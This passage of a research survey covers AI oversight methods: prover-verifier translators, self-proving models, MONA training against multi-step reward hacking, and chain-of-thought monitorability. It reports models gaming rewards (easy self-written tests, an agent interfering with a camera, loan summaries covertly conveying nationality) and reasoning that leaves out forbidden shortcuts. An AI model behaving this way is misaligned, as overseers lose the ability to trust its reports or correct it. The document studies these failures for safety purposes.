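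The paper gives the verifier's average scores during training, but not how many of the 583 right answers and 441 wrong ones it would accept. The answers' accuracy, 56.9%, doesn't determine how many errors get through. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of the right answers, which is 525. If it also accepts 5% of the wrong ones, 22 errors get through and make up 4% of everything accepted. If it accepts half of the wrong ones, about 220 get through and make up almost 30%.

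Ordinary prover-verifier training produced only 228 right answers, so the new system would deliver more accepted right answers even if its verifier accepted just 40% of its right answers and the ordinary verifier accepted all 228. The translator probably meets that low threshold, but it is unknown how many wrong answers the new system's verifier would also accept.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports acceptance figures for a protocol in which a verifier model questions a prover model before deciding whether to accept its answer. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 101 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 151 right answers and 7 of its 47 wrong ones. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, the same verifier accepted 24 of 96 right answers and 134 of 417 wrong ones. About 6% of the answers it accepted were wrong on the first test, and about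 85% were wrong on the second. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as its verifier, did better on the hard questions, but 110 of its 268 accepted answers were still wrong. One possible explanation in the paper is that a verifier without the relevant knowledge challenges only the claims it partly understands. Good acceptance rates on school arithmetic would therefore be weak evidence that the protocol works on harder subjects.

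### How fair was the comparison?

The gap between 22.3% and 56.9% reflects how much working came before the proof as well as the use of two models. In the ordinary game, the prover had to write its proof with no private working beforehand, whereas in the new system the solver's whole solution serves as working for the translator. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the prover's lack of prior reasoning may have been another main cause of the tax. A fairer comparison would be a single model that writes rough working first and then a proof, with only the proof going to the verifier. If that model also reached 57%, the benefit would come from the working, and a separate translator would be unnecessary.

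The ordinary version also stopped after four rounds, while the translator trained for eight.

Kim and Lee did no human study, so they base their claim that translations became more legible on their reading of samples, which generally grew shorter and better organised. A preliminary run with an even smaller verifier, Qwen2-0.5B, brought little visible improvement. Using a second model avoids some of the accuracy loss but requires more computing, because each answer takes two models to produce and the translator needs several rounds of training of its own.

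### When the solver is wrong

The solver was wrong on 440 of the 1,024 test problems, or 43%. A faithful translator has to present each of these wrong answers as the conclusion of a clear, step-by-step solution, without correcting it.

Kim and Lee's proof explicitly covers the case where the solver is wrong, in which both translators are meant to trick the verifier into accepting an incorrect answer. At equilibrium this does no harm, because a sound verifier gives every wrong answer a score of 0. But no training run reaches that equilibrium exactly, so the resulting system could include a translator trained to make the solver's mistakes persuasive.

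The reward they used in practice, a version of signed relative convincingness, departs from the theorem here. Each translation's verifier score is measured relative to other translations of the same solution. A faithful translation with an above-average score receives that relative score if the solver was right and the negative of it if the solver was wrong. A translation that changes the answer, or scores at or below the average, receives −2 whether the solver was right or wrong.

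Suppose four faithful translations have relative verifier scores of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. When the solver is right, their rewards are 1.34, 0.45, −2 and −2, in the same order, so training favours the most convincing translation. When the solver is wrong, the rewards are −1.34, −0.45, −2 and −2, so training favours the translation that is slightly more convincing than average. This removes the incentive to defend a wrong answer as persuasively as possible, but a translation that made the mistake obvious would get a low verifier score and therefore the minimum reward.

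The translator also isn't told whether the solver was right, so it can treat correct and incorrect answers differently only if it can recognise mistakes itself. If it can, the most useful thing it could do is point to the step that doesn't follow, but the instructions don't allow this and the reward doesn't encourage it. Letting the translator return "no proof found" would fit the acceptance rule better, since the verifier could then reject the answer without finding the flaw.

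### A proof written after the answer

The translator writes its justification after the answer is fixed. This order need not matter for deciding whether the answer is correct, though we might call it rationalising if a person did it.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* uses the phrase "verifiability without transparency" to mean that someone can check a claim without knowing how the model arrived at it. Suppose an AI system produces a conference schedule and claims that it meets all 40 requirements, such as not placing one speaker in two rooms at once. An organiser who checks one requirement at random will catch a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/40, whether the system planned it carefully or guessed.

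Checking requirements at random is a weak check. If there is only one conflict, the organiser needs 119 random checks, with repeats allowed, to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Going through all 40 requirements would be quicker. Some claims allow much stronger spot checks. To test whether A times B equals C, where all three are large tables of numbers, a computer can multiply both sides by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. This takes far less work than multiplying A by B, and it exposes a wrong C at least half the time, so a wrong C passes five independent tests with probability at most 1/32. A justification is useful for spot checks when a mistake anywhere in it shows up in most of the places a checker might look.

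The order matters once people draw conclusions beyond the one answer. A solver might reach 168 by a faulty method that happens to work on this problem, and the translator might replace it with a valid derivation. That derivation would justify accepting the answer, but not inferring that the solver can handle similar problems. Kim and Lee instruct the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but their faithfulness measure compares only final answers, so the reward doesn't enforce this.

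Separate models have the advantage of preserving the solver's original working, so someone who wants to know how the solver reached the answer can still read it. Kirchner and colleagues gave a related reason for proposing a translator: training the working itself to look good might teach a model to hide its intent.

### Models that prove their own answers correct

People can only test whether a trained verifier is sound. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a handwritten verifier whose soundness people can prove mathematically.

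Their definition starts from a verifier program with soundness error s, which means the program accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, whatever the question and whatever the prover does. A model is β-self-proving if, on a question drawn from the intended range, it gives an answer and a proof that the program accepts with probability at least β. Its answers are then right with probability at least β − s. The success rate β is an average over questions, but the bound s holds for each question, so a user can rely on a particular answer that the program accepts.

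They tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 6, and the proof is a pair of numbers, −1 and 3, for which 48 × (−1) + 18 × 3 = 6. Any number that divides both 48 and 18 also divides this sum, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. The program therefore only has to check that 6 divides both numbers and that the sum is right. Every right answer has such a proof and no wrong answer does, so s is 0.

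The models were tiny, with 6.3 million parameters. Amit and colleagues tested them on 1,000 new pairs of numbers up to 10,000.

| Training | Right answers | Right and proved | Right but not proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 998 | none attempted | – |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 988 | 603 | 385 |
| The same, then reward for each accepted proof | 989 | 783 | 206 |
| Examples of proofs with working | 986 | 960 | 26 |

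The three models that wrote proofs were almost equally accurate, but the number of right answers the verifier accepted from each ranged from 603 to 960. Learning to write proofs lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, while far more right answers were lost because they had no valid proof. Kim and Lee's results don't include this second loss.

In the last row's experiment, the model learned to write some intermediate steps of the calculation first, and a simple program removed them before the proof went to the verifier. A single model trained this way proved 96% of its answers without a translator. The task is far narrower than word problems, but the result also supports the suspicion that, in the comparison, a lack of intermediate steps held back the prover in the ordinary game.

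Handwritten verifiers also take work to set up, because each task needs its own program and, with current methods, its own model. Hammond and Adam-Day, contrasting this approach with trained verifiers, point out that somebody also has to design the proof system. In this test, the program could have computed the divisor itself with a method known since antiquity. The approach becomes valuable when finding an answer is hard and a precise check is easy to write, but many tasks people give AI systems have no such check.

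Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, extend provable checking to some tasks that depend on human judgment, such as deciding whether each passage of a long legal contract is acceptable. They treat such a task as a calculation that can draw on a person's judgment at many points, and they look for ways to verify the result using only a few judgments. This can't be done for every task, because if the result depends on every judgment, the verifier has to check them all.

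The verifier can spot-check a result that is robust, meaning that it would stay the same if a small fraction ε of the judgments changed. In the paper's most efficient protocol for this case, the number of human judgments grows in proportion to 1/ε, however many judgments the whole task involves. That protocol is secure against provers with realistic computing power, but not against provers with unlimited computing power. A separate protocol covers tasks that consult a source with a strict algebraic structure, and it needs to consult that source only once.

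Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a result that one mistake could overturn would not mean much. They suggest creating it through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. But some results legitimately depend on a single passage. If one ruinous clause among 500 makes a contract unacceptable, then ε has to be below 1/500, and the verifier again has to check hundreds of clauses. Asking five people about each clause guards against their mistakes, but the ruinous clause still accounts for only one in every 500 judgments.

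## Rewarding only plans that an overseer can judge in advance

A lawyer can read every clause of a contract before anyone signs it. A plan to reorganise a warehouse is harder to check in advance, because only its results show whether it is good. Waiting for the results may not help, because the AI system could have distorted them, as with the firewall that turns off its own alarms.

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. A chatbot can do this in a single reply by telling users what they want to hear. Other hacks take several steps. For example, a system might set itself an easy test and then pass it, and a person who looks at each step separately may see nothing wrong. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method from Google DeepMind, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval,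 that is aimed at these multi-step hacks.

In MONA, an overseer (the evaluator of the earlier sections) forecasts how useful each step will be for the rest of the task. Training rewards the step according to this forecast and ignores the eventual outcome. Training therefore doesn't favour a hack as long as the steps leading up to it look no better to the overseer than the alternatives, even if the overseer wouldn't recognise the hack itself.

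### The two objectives

Write sᵢ for the situation at step i, aᵢ for the system's action and r for the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the system to choose the action that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …],

where E is an average over what might happen next and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA trains it to maximise

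rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. Later rewards don't appear in this formula, so all the foresight that training adds comes from the overseer.

Suppose a system runs a warehouse for two months. In the first month it chooses a layout, in the second it works with that layout, and the reward counts orders delivered on time. One layout is familiar, and the other makes no sense to anybody on the staff. With γ = 1, the numbers might be:

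| Layout | Reward in month 1 | Reward in month 2 | Overseer's forecast for month 2 | Ordinary objective | MONA objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Unfamiliar | 0 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 2 |

Ordinary training favours the unfamiliar layout by 9 to 6, and MONA favours the familiar one by 6 to 2. A system in MONA training may still try the unfamiliar layout and collect 9 points in the second month, but those points reinforce only what it did that month, not its choice of layout.

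The strange layout could score 9 because it is ingenious, or because it somehow keeps late orders out of the count. Suppose its true value is 9 in the first case and 1 in the second. By choosing the familiar layout, MONA loses 3 points in the first case and gains 5 in the second. MONA does better on average if the chance that the strange layout is good is below 5/8, or 62.5%.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, at each step, a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only its current situation, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. An agent in ordinary training has an incentive to influence every later situation and reward as well. A MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer within a single step. The theorem also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because an agent might take the first step of a hack by accident, or might have picked up long-term aims elsewhere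 in its training.

### Three tests

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. Both methods received the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the coding experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program. A second copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The model's reward depended mainly on how many of the tests its program passed. The setup imitates the situation of a developer who needs an AI system's help to judge its work. Gemini was already so good at these problems that the team had to instruct it to be a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement.

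Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but easy tests, then programs that did little more than pass them. This model earned more measured reward than one trained with MONA, but its programs did much worse on a separate set of high-quality tests.

Undemanding tests are still correct, so it is not obvious why the model trained with MONA didn't write them. Daniel Filan raised this with David Lindner, one of MONA's authors, in a podcast interview, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025). Lindner thought the rating model probably rated thorough tests slightly higher, as a person would, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA removes the incentive to prepare a hack, but it provides no incentive against preparing one if the overseer is indifferent between the two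 kinds of test. An overseer following the acceptance rule would have to give a step they can't judge a lower score than one they can see is good.

The loan test also had two steps. The model summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that cash flow predicted the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

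The MONA model reached roughly this level. The ordinarily trained model scored well above it, although its summaries almost never triggered the monitor. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality and that the wording of its summaries conveyed the applicant's nationality. The MONA model's score stayed about the same.

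One run accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalising them, but the ordinarily trained model still conveyed nationality only indirectly. The team's follow-up post, *MONA: Three Month Later* (2025), suggests that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality. If so, a model can learn to leave things out of its written reasoning even when nobody penalises it for including them.

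The third setting was a small simulated board on which an agent pushed boxes into a hole. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera ended the round when it detected one going in. But the reward counted every box, so an agent that interfered with the camera could score twice. In place of an overseer, a formula calculated how well the agent was likely to do if it behaved as intended from then on.

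*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from data that the DeepMind team released. After ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of rounds and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After MONA training, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of rounds. The DeepMind team also began MONA training with an agent that always cheated, and the cheating disappeared.

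The researchers also used the board to test intermediate methods, in which the agent learned from the rewards of the next few steps as well as from the overseer. The agent cheated more often when it looked further ahead. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's forecasts, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with large errors, it performed well without cheating in some settings.

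### Why the overseer must not look at the results

The method stops working if the approval depends on the results. In a variant of the loan test, the team replaced the overseer's forecast with the reward that a fixed copy of the model earned when it made the decision from the summary. The agent soon learned to word its summaries to sway the fixed copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

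Farquhar and colleagues order the kinds of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The most cautious overseer approves a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. A less strict overseer approves a step if it looks useful, assuming the system will carry on. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than producing one. At the other extreme, the overseer lets the whole plan run and computes the approval from the final reward, which turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

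### What MONA gives up

In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues write that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because people did not foresee its value. MONA's caution would have no benefit in Go, where the rules define winning exactly, but it could help in the warehouse, where nobody can be sure that the reward measures the right thing.

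Two theorems describe how well a MONA system can perform. If the overseer's forecasts match what the best strategy would achieve from each situation, MONA finds an optimal strategy. If they match what a particular expert would achieve, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Suppose the expert's next move would lead to a total reward of 6, but a different move would let the expert reach 7. A system that imitates the expert gets 6. MONA chooses the better move and makes the same comparison at every later step, so it gets at least 7. A MONA system can therefore outperform its overseer, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer recognises.

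Neither the theorems nor the three tests show how large the loss is when the overseer's forecasts are imperfect, as real overseers' forecasts are. MONA produced better programs than ordinary training did. In the loan test, the extra reward that MONA missed came from using nationality, which the designers wanted it to ignore. The researchers chose settings in which ordinary training goes wrong, and none includes a good plan that the overseer fails to recognize. The random errors on the board come closest, but an overseer with a blind spot makes the same mistake every time, so more training will not average it out.

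Heath's own experiments used an overseer that had to learn instead of the formula on the board. One simple statistical model estimated the chance that an action was part of intended behaviour, and another estimated the chance that it was part of cheating. The overseer's approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer.

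Heath attributes this very large apparent loss mainly to too little training. The run lasted 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million. Most of the configurations ran only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything also has little opportunity to cheat. The learned overseer differs from the kind intended for MONA because it needed training data on what cheating looks like. There is still no good measurement of how much performance a capable system loses under MONA.

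Lindner told Filan that the project's main unmet goal was to produce realistic demonstrations. When the work began, language-model agents rarely tried sensible strategies that training could reinforce. He expected such experiments to be much easier by 2025.

The DeepMind team did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could still mostly detect and correct. It suggested an exception where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable. Chatbot training already resembled MONA in one respect, since people usually rate single replies. MONA's drawbacks arise mainly when a system works through a long task and developers would otherwise reward the final result.

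### Helping the overseer see further

The loss shrinks as the overseer's forecasts improve. In the warehouse example, a system trained with MONA would choose the unfamiliar layout if the overseer's forecast for it rose from 2 to above 6. If the layout is good, an explanation from the system or a study by logistics experts might raise the forecast that far. Training can use forecasts that would take far too long to make while the system is at work. Farquhar and colleagues mention tournaments and whole research projects as possible sources of approval.

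Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that Move 37 was out of reach. Commentators found it strange but did not dismiss it, and he thought a top player might have rated it highly at the time. Some openings that Go programs discovered look bad at first and make sense only about ten moves later, in a game of around 200. Lindner added that a team of experts could debate such a move before scoring it. He often recognises excellent research proposals that he would not have thought of himself, which makes him optimistic that MONA could produce systems well beyond human level.

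Filan proposed an experiment to measure how much performance is lost by using MONA. Researchers would train a Go program with MONA, using approval from a program that plays like a strong amateur, and see how far the trained program surpasses its overseer. Go would suit this well because the final score is indisputable, so any shortfall would come from the overseer's limits.

Developers can also change how much work counts as one step. Lindner suggests making each step as long as possible while keeping it too short for the system to cause a catastrophe or set up something people cannot undo. For a research agent, this might mean judging its approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. Longer steps let the system discover more for itself but give it more opportunity to mislead the overseer within a step.

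Some kinds of help for the overseer bring the original problem back. Suppose the overseer relies on a prediction market, where people bet on the reward a plan will earn. In the loan test, traders might notice that a summary gives away the applicant's nationality and correctly bet on a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would earn that reward. Filan concludes that the danger arises only when an overseer foresees the high reward but not the improper way it comes about. Help for the overseer should therefore explain how a plan is supposed to work, not just forecast its success.

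The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised an earlier objection in 2020. He argued that approval depends on a future the overseer imagines, so a system could plan far ahead to make that future look good. Lindner accepts that such a system could score well under MONA, but he thinks training is unlikely to produce one, because training changes a system in small steps and each step would have to be rewarded. Filan was less sure, because if a slightly misleading action earns slightly more approval, small steps could lead to a very misleading one. Neither had experimental evidence for his view.

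### Supervising the process instead of the result

The idea of judging work by its process is older than MONA. Ought (2022), a research organisation, described two opposite ways of building AI systems, with many mixtures in between. A process-based system breaks a task into parts that people understand, and people supervise its reasoning directly. Developers train an outcome-based system as a whole on final results.

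One of its examples is a system that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. The outcome-based version learns from the company's returns and comes to favour decisions that look good in hindsight. The process-based version imitates decisions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to evaluate them thoroughly. In an intermediate version, people choose several decisions that look about equally good, and an opaque predictor of long-term results picks one. This keeps some of the predictor's advantage and limits the harm it can do, because people have already reviewed and approved every option.

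Ought gave two reasons for preferring to supervise process rather than outcomes. First, some tasks, such as long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research, take too long to produce outcomes to learn from. Second, as systems become more capable, training on outcomes gives them more opportunity to game the measure. One objection, which appears alongside the proposal, is that human supervision is scarce and might do more good if people used it to specify the desired outcome better. That is plausible where someone can eventually measure the outcome well, but better specification does not help with outcomes the system can tamper with.

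One of the MONA paper's authors traces the idea to Paul Christiano, whose essay on approval-directed agents came up earlier, and says it matches one early version of process-based supervision. These remarks appear in the comments on *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a summary by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah (2025). Unlike strict imitation, MONA lets the system propose steps that no person would have thought of, as long as the overseer sees their value.

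The term "process supervision" has since changed meaning. Lindner says people now mostly use it for rewarding each step and then training the system to maximise the sum of those rewards. This leaves the incentive for multi-step hacks in place, since a system can follow a process that looks good and still arrange a high reward at the end. The DeepMind tests support this, because ordinary training went wrong there even though the system received feedback on every step.

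### Thinking in concepts that people can follow

Under MONA, an overseer judges what the system proposes, regardless of the thinking that produced it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, suggested a stricter requirement in a passage of fiction that someone reposted as *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. Corrigibility is a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. The passage lists principles for building a limited AI system in an emergency. One of them, "conceptual legibility", is that the system should as far as possible think in concepts that have "short descriptions in the mental language of its operators".

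If a system's real plan is beyond human understanding, its explanation can only be text chosen to make its operators feel that they understand. According to the passage, this is dangerous. The warning applies directly to MONA, where the system may explain a step before the overseer scores it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations can make single-step reward hacking more likely. If the system already reasoned in familiar concepts, people could inspect its reasoning and depend less on its explanation.

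The passage also recommends short-sighted planning, but it handles long-term effects differently. A separate component checks whether a short-term plan has long-range effects and outputs only yes or no. The planner never uses these outputs to improve its plans. In MONA, the forecast of long-term value is the training reward, so the system learns to produce whatever raises it. Keeping the check separate protects it from this optimization pressure, but a yes or no gives the system far less guidance about which plans are worth pursuing.

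Yudkowsky lists goals but no training method, and he doesn't explain in the passage how to make a neural network think in human concepts. A commenter in the online discussion *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* argues that a list of principles is the wrong level of abstraction, and that people should ask which features of a system's construction or operation would make it corrigible. MONA is more limited, but it does specify such a feature, since developers can cut the link between later rewards and earlier steps with a small change to an existing training program.

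## Keeping a model's written reasoning readable

Before a modern language model answers a hard question, it usually writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, which is often much longer than the answer. People who want checkable answers often want this reasoning to be readable too, because it can help when the answer alone is hard to judge. The network administrator in the firewall example can't evaluate 3,000 rules in an afternoon. But if the system writes in its reasoning that two of the rules are there only to make a failing test pass, the administrator knows to check those two.

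Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call reasoning in human language a "unique opportunity" for AI safety because people can monitor it for an intent to misbehave, but they add that this opportunity may be fragile. People must be able to read the text before they can judge whether it reveals what a model is trying to do.

A model can give a readable answer after pages of reasoning that nobody could follow. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning and the answer formed a single text, so training for correctness alone made the text people read harder to follow. Newer models write the two separately, and developers train the final answer to suit its readers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning in effect searches for whatever reasoning best helps the model reach a high-reward answer.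 The reasoning starts out as ordinary language because the model learned from human writing, but rewarding the answer does nothing to keep it that way.

### Legibility and coverage

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give each chain of thought two scores from 0 to 4:

- **Legibility:** can a person follow the reasoning without help, in the language of the original question?
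- **Coverage:** does the reasoning contain every non-trivial step that the person would need to arrive at the answer?

Legibility in this sense doesn't make an answer checkable, since a text can be easy to follow and still leave out the step that matters. Some examples in the grading instructions show how the scores can differ. The question, written in English, is to find the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4.

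| Reasoning before the answer "5" | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| States Pythagoras' theorem and works through to √25 = 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the complete argument in German | 0 | 4 |
| Works from √(3² + 4²) to 5 without mentioning the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Says only that it must compute √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, grades the reasoning for legibility and coverage. To test its grading, the researchers deliberately damaged good reasoning. When they encoded the text or swapped its words for nonsense, the legibility score fell to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. When they deleted steps, the coverage score fell, but legibility often stayed high.

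They then graded five models on difficult science questions, competition mathematics and puzzles. The scores are percentages of the maximum.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

No chain of thought scored below 2 for legibility. Gaps in the reasoning were more common than poor legibility. R1 sometimes left out most of the calculations, and Qwen3 sometimes included a crucial step that seemed to be a guess but was not labeled as one. Results were similar with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader, though Qwen3's legibility dropped to 93.6%.

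GPT-OSS-120B gets a high legibility score here, yet it came eleventh out of 12 when Roytburg and colleagues measured how much its reasoning helped a weaker model finish the problem. The two results are compatible because a reader can understand every sentence in the first half of an argument without knowing how to complete it. A high legibility score therefore doesn't show that a weaker evaluator can use the reasoning.

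The scores also cover only questions that the model answered correctly. Emmons and colleagues excluded wrong answers because a hard question can confuse a model, and the scores would then partly measure its ability. That is sensible for tracking changes between models, but the acceptance rule also needs evaluators to reject wrong answers, and these scores don't show whether a reader would notice a mistake. The scores don't come from human readers either. A capable grader may consider a step too obvious to write down when the person relying on the answer needs to see it.

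### Gibberish from a badly configured server

Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) examined 14 models and found that three of them, DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning but then gave coherent answers. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was more legible. Larger models tended to produce less legible reasoning than smaller ones trained the same way, and legibility fell as the questions got harder. When Jose cut the reasoning off at a legibility threshold, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the unreadable text was of some use to the models.

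The blogger nostalgebraist doubted the result for R1. Anyone can run R1 on their own servers, and in nostalgebraist's experience a badly configured server often makes it produce gibberish in both its answers and its reasoning. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on 100 graduate-level science questions, with three attempts at each, and changed only the company running the model. In the table, a higher illegibility score means less readable reasoning.

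| | Jose's run (Targon) | Rerun (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Jose had reported scores above 7 for 29.4% of R1's attempts, but in the rerun none scored above 5. On the questions with the least readable reasoning in Jose's data, R1 was wrong 78% of the time on Targon's servers and 48% of the time on Novita's, which suggests that the problem was with Targon's servers. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both companies had compressed the model to the same numerical precision, so compression doesn't explain the difference.

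Jose replied that this was "pretty convincing" and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. The automatic grader had also scored some reasoning as more illegible than it was, when it was only hard to follow.

Emmons and colleagues found a high legibility score for R1, which fits the rerun. But it is weaker support than it seems, because they would have excluded every attempt that ended in a wrong answer, and those made up about 70% of the least readable attempts in Jose's data.

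Jose still believes that models benefit somewhat from unreadable reasoning. Such reasoning could help a model, but less than clear reasoning would have. In a test with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, Jose found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness, although legible reasoning did noticeably better or worse on many individual questions. The blogger suspects that the gibberish from Targon's servers contributed almost nothing, but did not test this.

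The rerun covers only R1, so it neither confirms nor refutes the findings on the other 13 models or the trend towards less legible reasoning in larger models. Unreadable reasoning isn't always caused by a server fault, either. By nostalgebraist's own account, OpenAI's o3 begins its reasoning on such questions in odd but understandable wording, which soon becomes much stranger. So a clear answer can follow unreadable reasoning, but R1 is no longer good evidence that training on answers commonly has this effect.

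### Paying for readability with computation

In its 2025 study, OpenAI measured monitorability, a broader concept than legibility. OpenAI defined it as how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict some property of a system's behaviour, such as whether it relied on a hint. The researchers built 13 evaluations spanning 24 test environments. In almost every setting, a monitor given the chain of thought did much better than one given only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

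To measure this tradeoff, they trained a series of models whose pretraining compute differed by up to a factor of about 100, then applied reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. They ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort, which affects how much a model writes before answering, and compared models at equal capability. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a large one that reasoned briefly, and the small model was easier to monitor.

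A likely reason is that a large model does more computation for each token, the word or piece of a word that it writes at each step. It can therefore work out inside the network some intermediate results that a small model would have to write down.

Suppose a company is choosing between three options, with invented numbers:

| Option | Compute per token | Tokens written | Total compute | Accuracy |
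|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 70% |
| Small model, long reasoning | 2 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 70% |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 10 | 4,000 | 40,000 | 73% |

If the small model is the easiest to monitor, the company can measure the disadvantage of choosing it in two ways. Compared with the first option, the small model uses twice as much computation to reach the same accuracy. Compared with the third, it uses the same amount of computation, but its accuracy is three points lower. OpenAI calls both a "monitorability tax". It describes the loss of capability as small and the gain in monitorability as large, and expects that developers may have to accept such a trade when the stakes are high.

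The comparison leaves out waiting time, which could matter a great deal when an answer takes ten times as many tokens. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. It measured capability on the same kinds of task it used in training, so the tradeoff could differ on unfamiliar work.

One way to reduce the overhead is to do extra checking only when an answer looks doubtful. OpenAI asked a model follow-up questions about its answer, with the earlier reasoning still available to it. This helped monitors, especially when the original reasoning had been short. Monitors benefited less if they saw only the model's reply, without the new reasoning behind it.

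Developers have an incentive to shorten a model's reasoning because every token costs money. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured how shortening it affects readability. They trained GPT-OSS-120B to write less while still answering correctly, and had a language model grade its reasoning for legibility and coverage. They combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product, so perfectly legible reasoning (4) with poor coverage (1) gets only 2.

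They then tried to undo the damage with a second round of training that rewarded reasoning that made the model's final output easier to predict.

| Test | Score before shortening | Score after shortening | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| Broad academic exam (MMLU-Pro) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
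| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

In science, giving up a fifth of the reduction in reasoning length recovered more than half of the lost readability. The tradeoff was worse in mathematics, where giving up over a quarter of the reduction recovered less than a quarter of the loss. Accuracy on the academic exam and in mathematics stayed the same or improved, so the drawback was longer reasoning rather than worse answers. The initial drop in readability was also small, about a third of a point or less on a four-point scale.

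### Why a penalty on the reasoning can backfire

Emmons and colleagues advise against using their scores to reward reasoning that reads well. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Reasoning is useful as evidence because nobody has selected it for the impression it makes.

Suppose a model can attempt a coding task honestly, which passes the test 60% of the time, or take a forbidden shortcut, which always passes. Passing earns 1 point. To discourage shortcuts, the developer has a grader subtract 1 point whenever the reasoning mentions one. An honest attempt then earns 0.6 points on average, and a shortcut that the reasoning mentions earns 0. A shortcut that the reasoning leaves out still earns 1, so training favours it over honest work.

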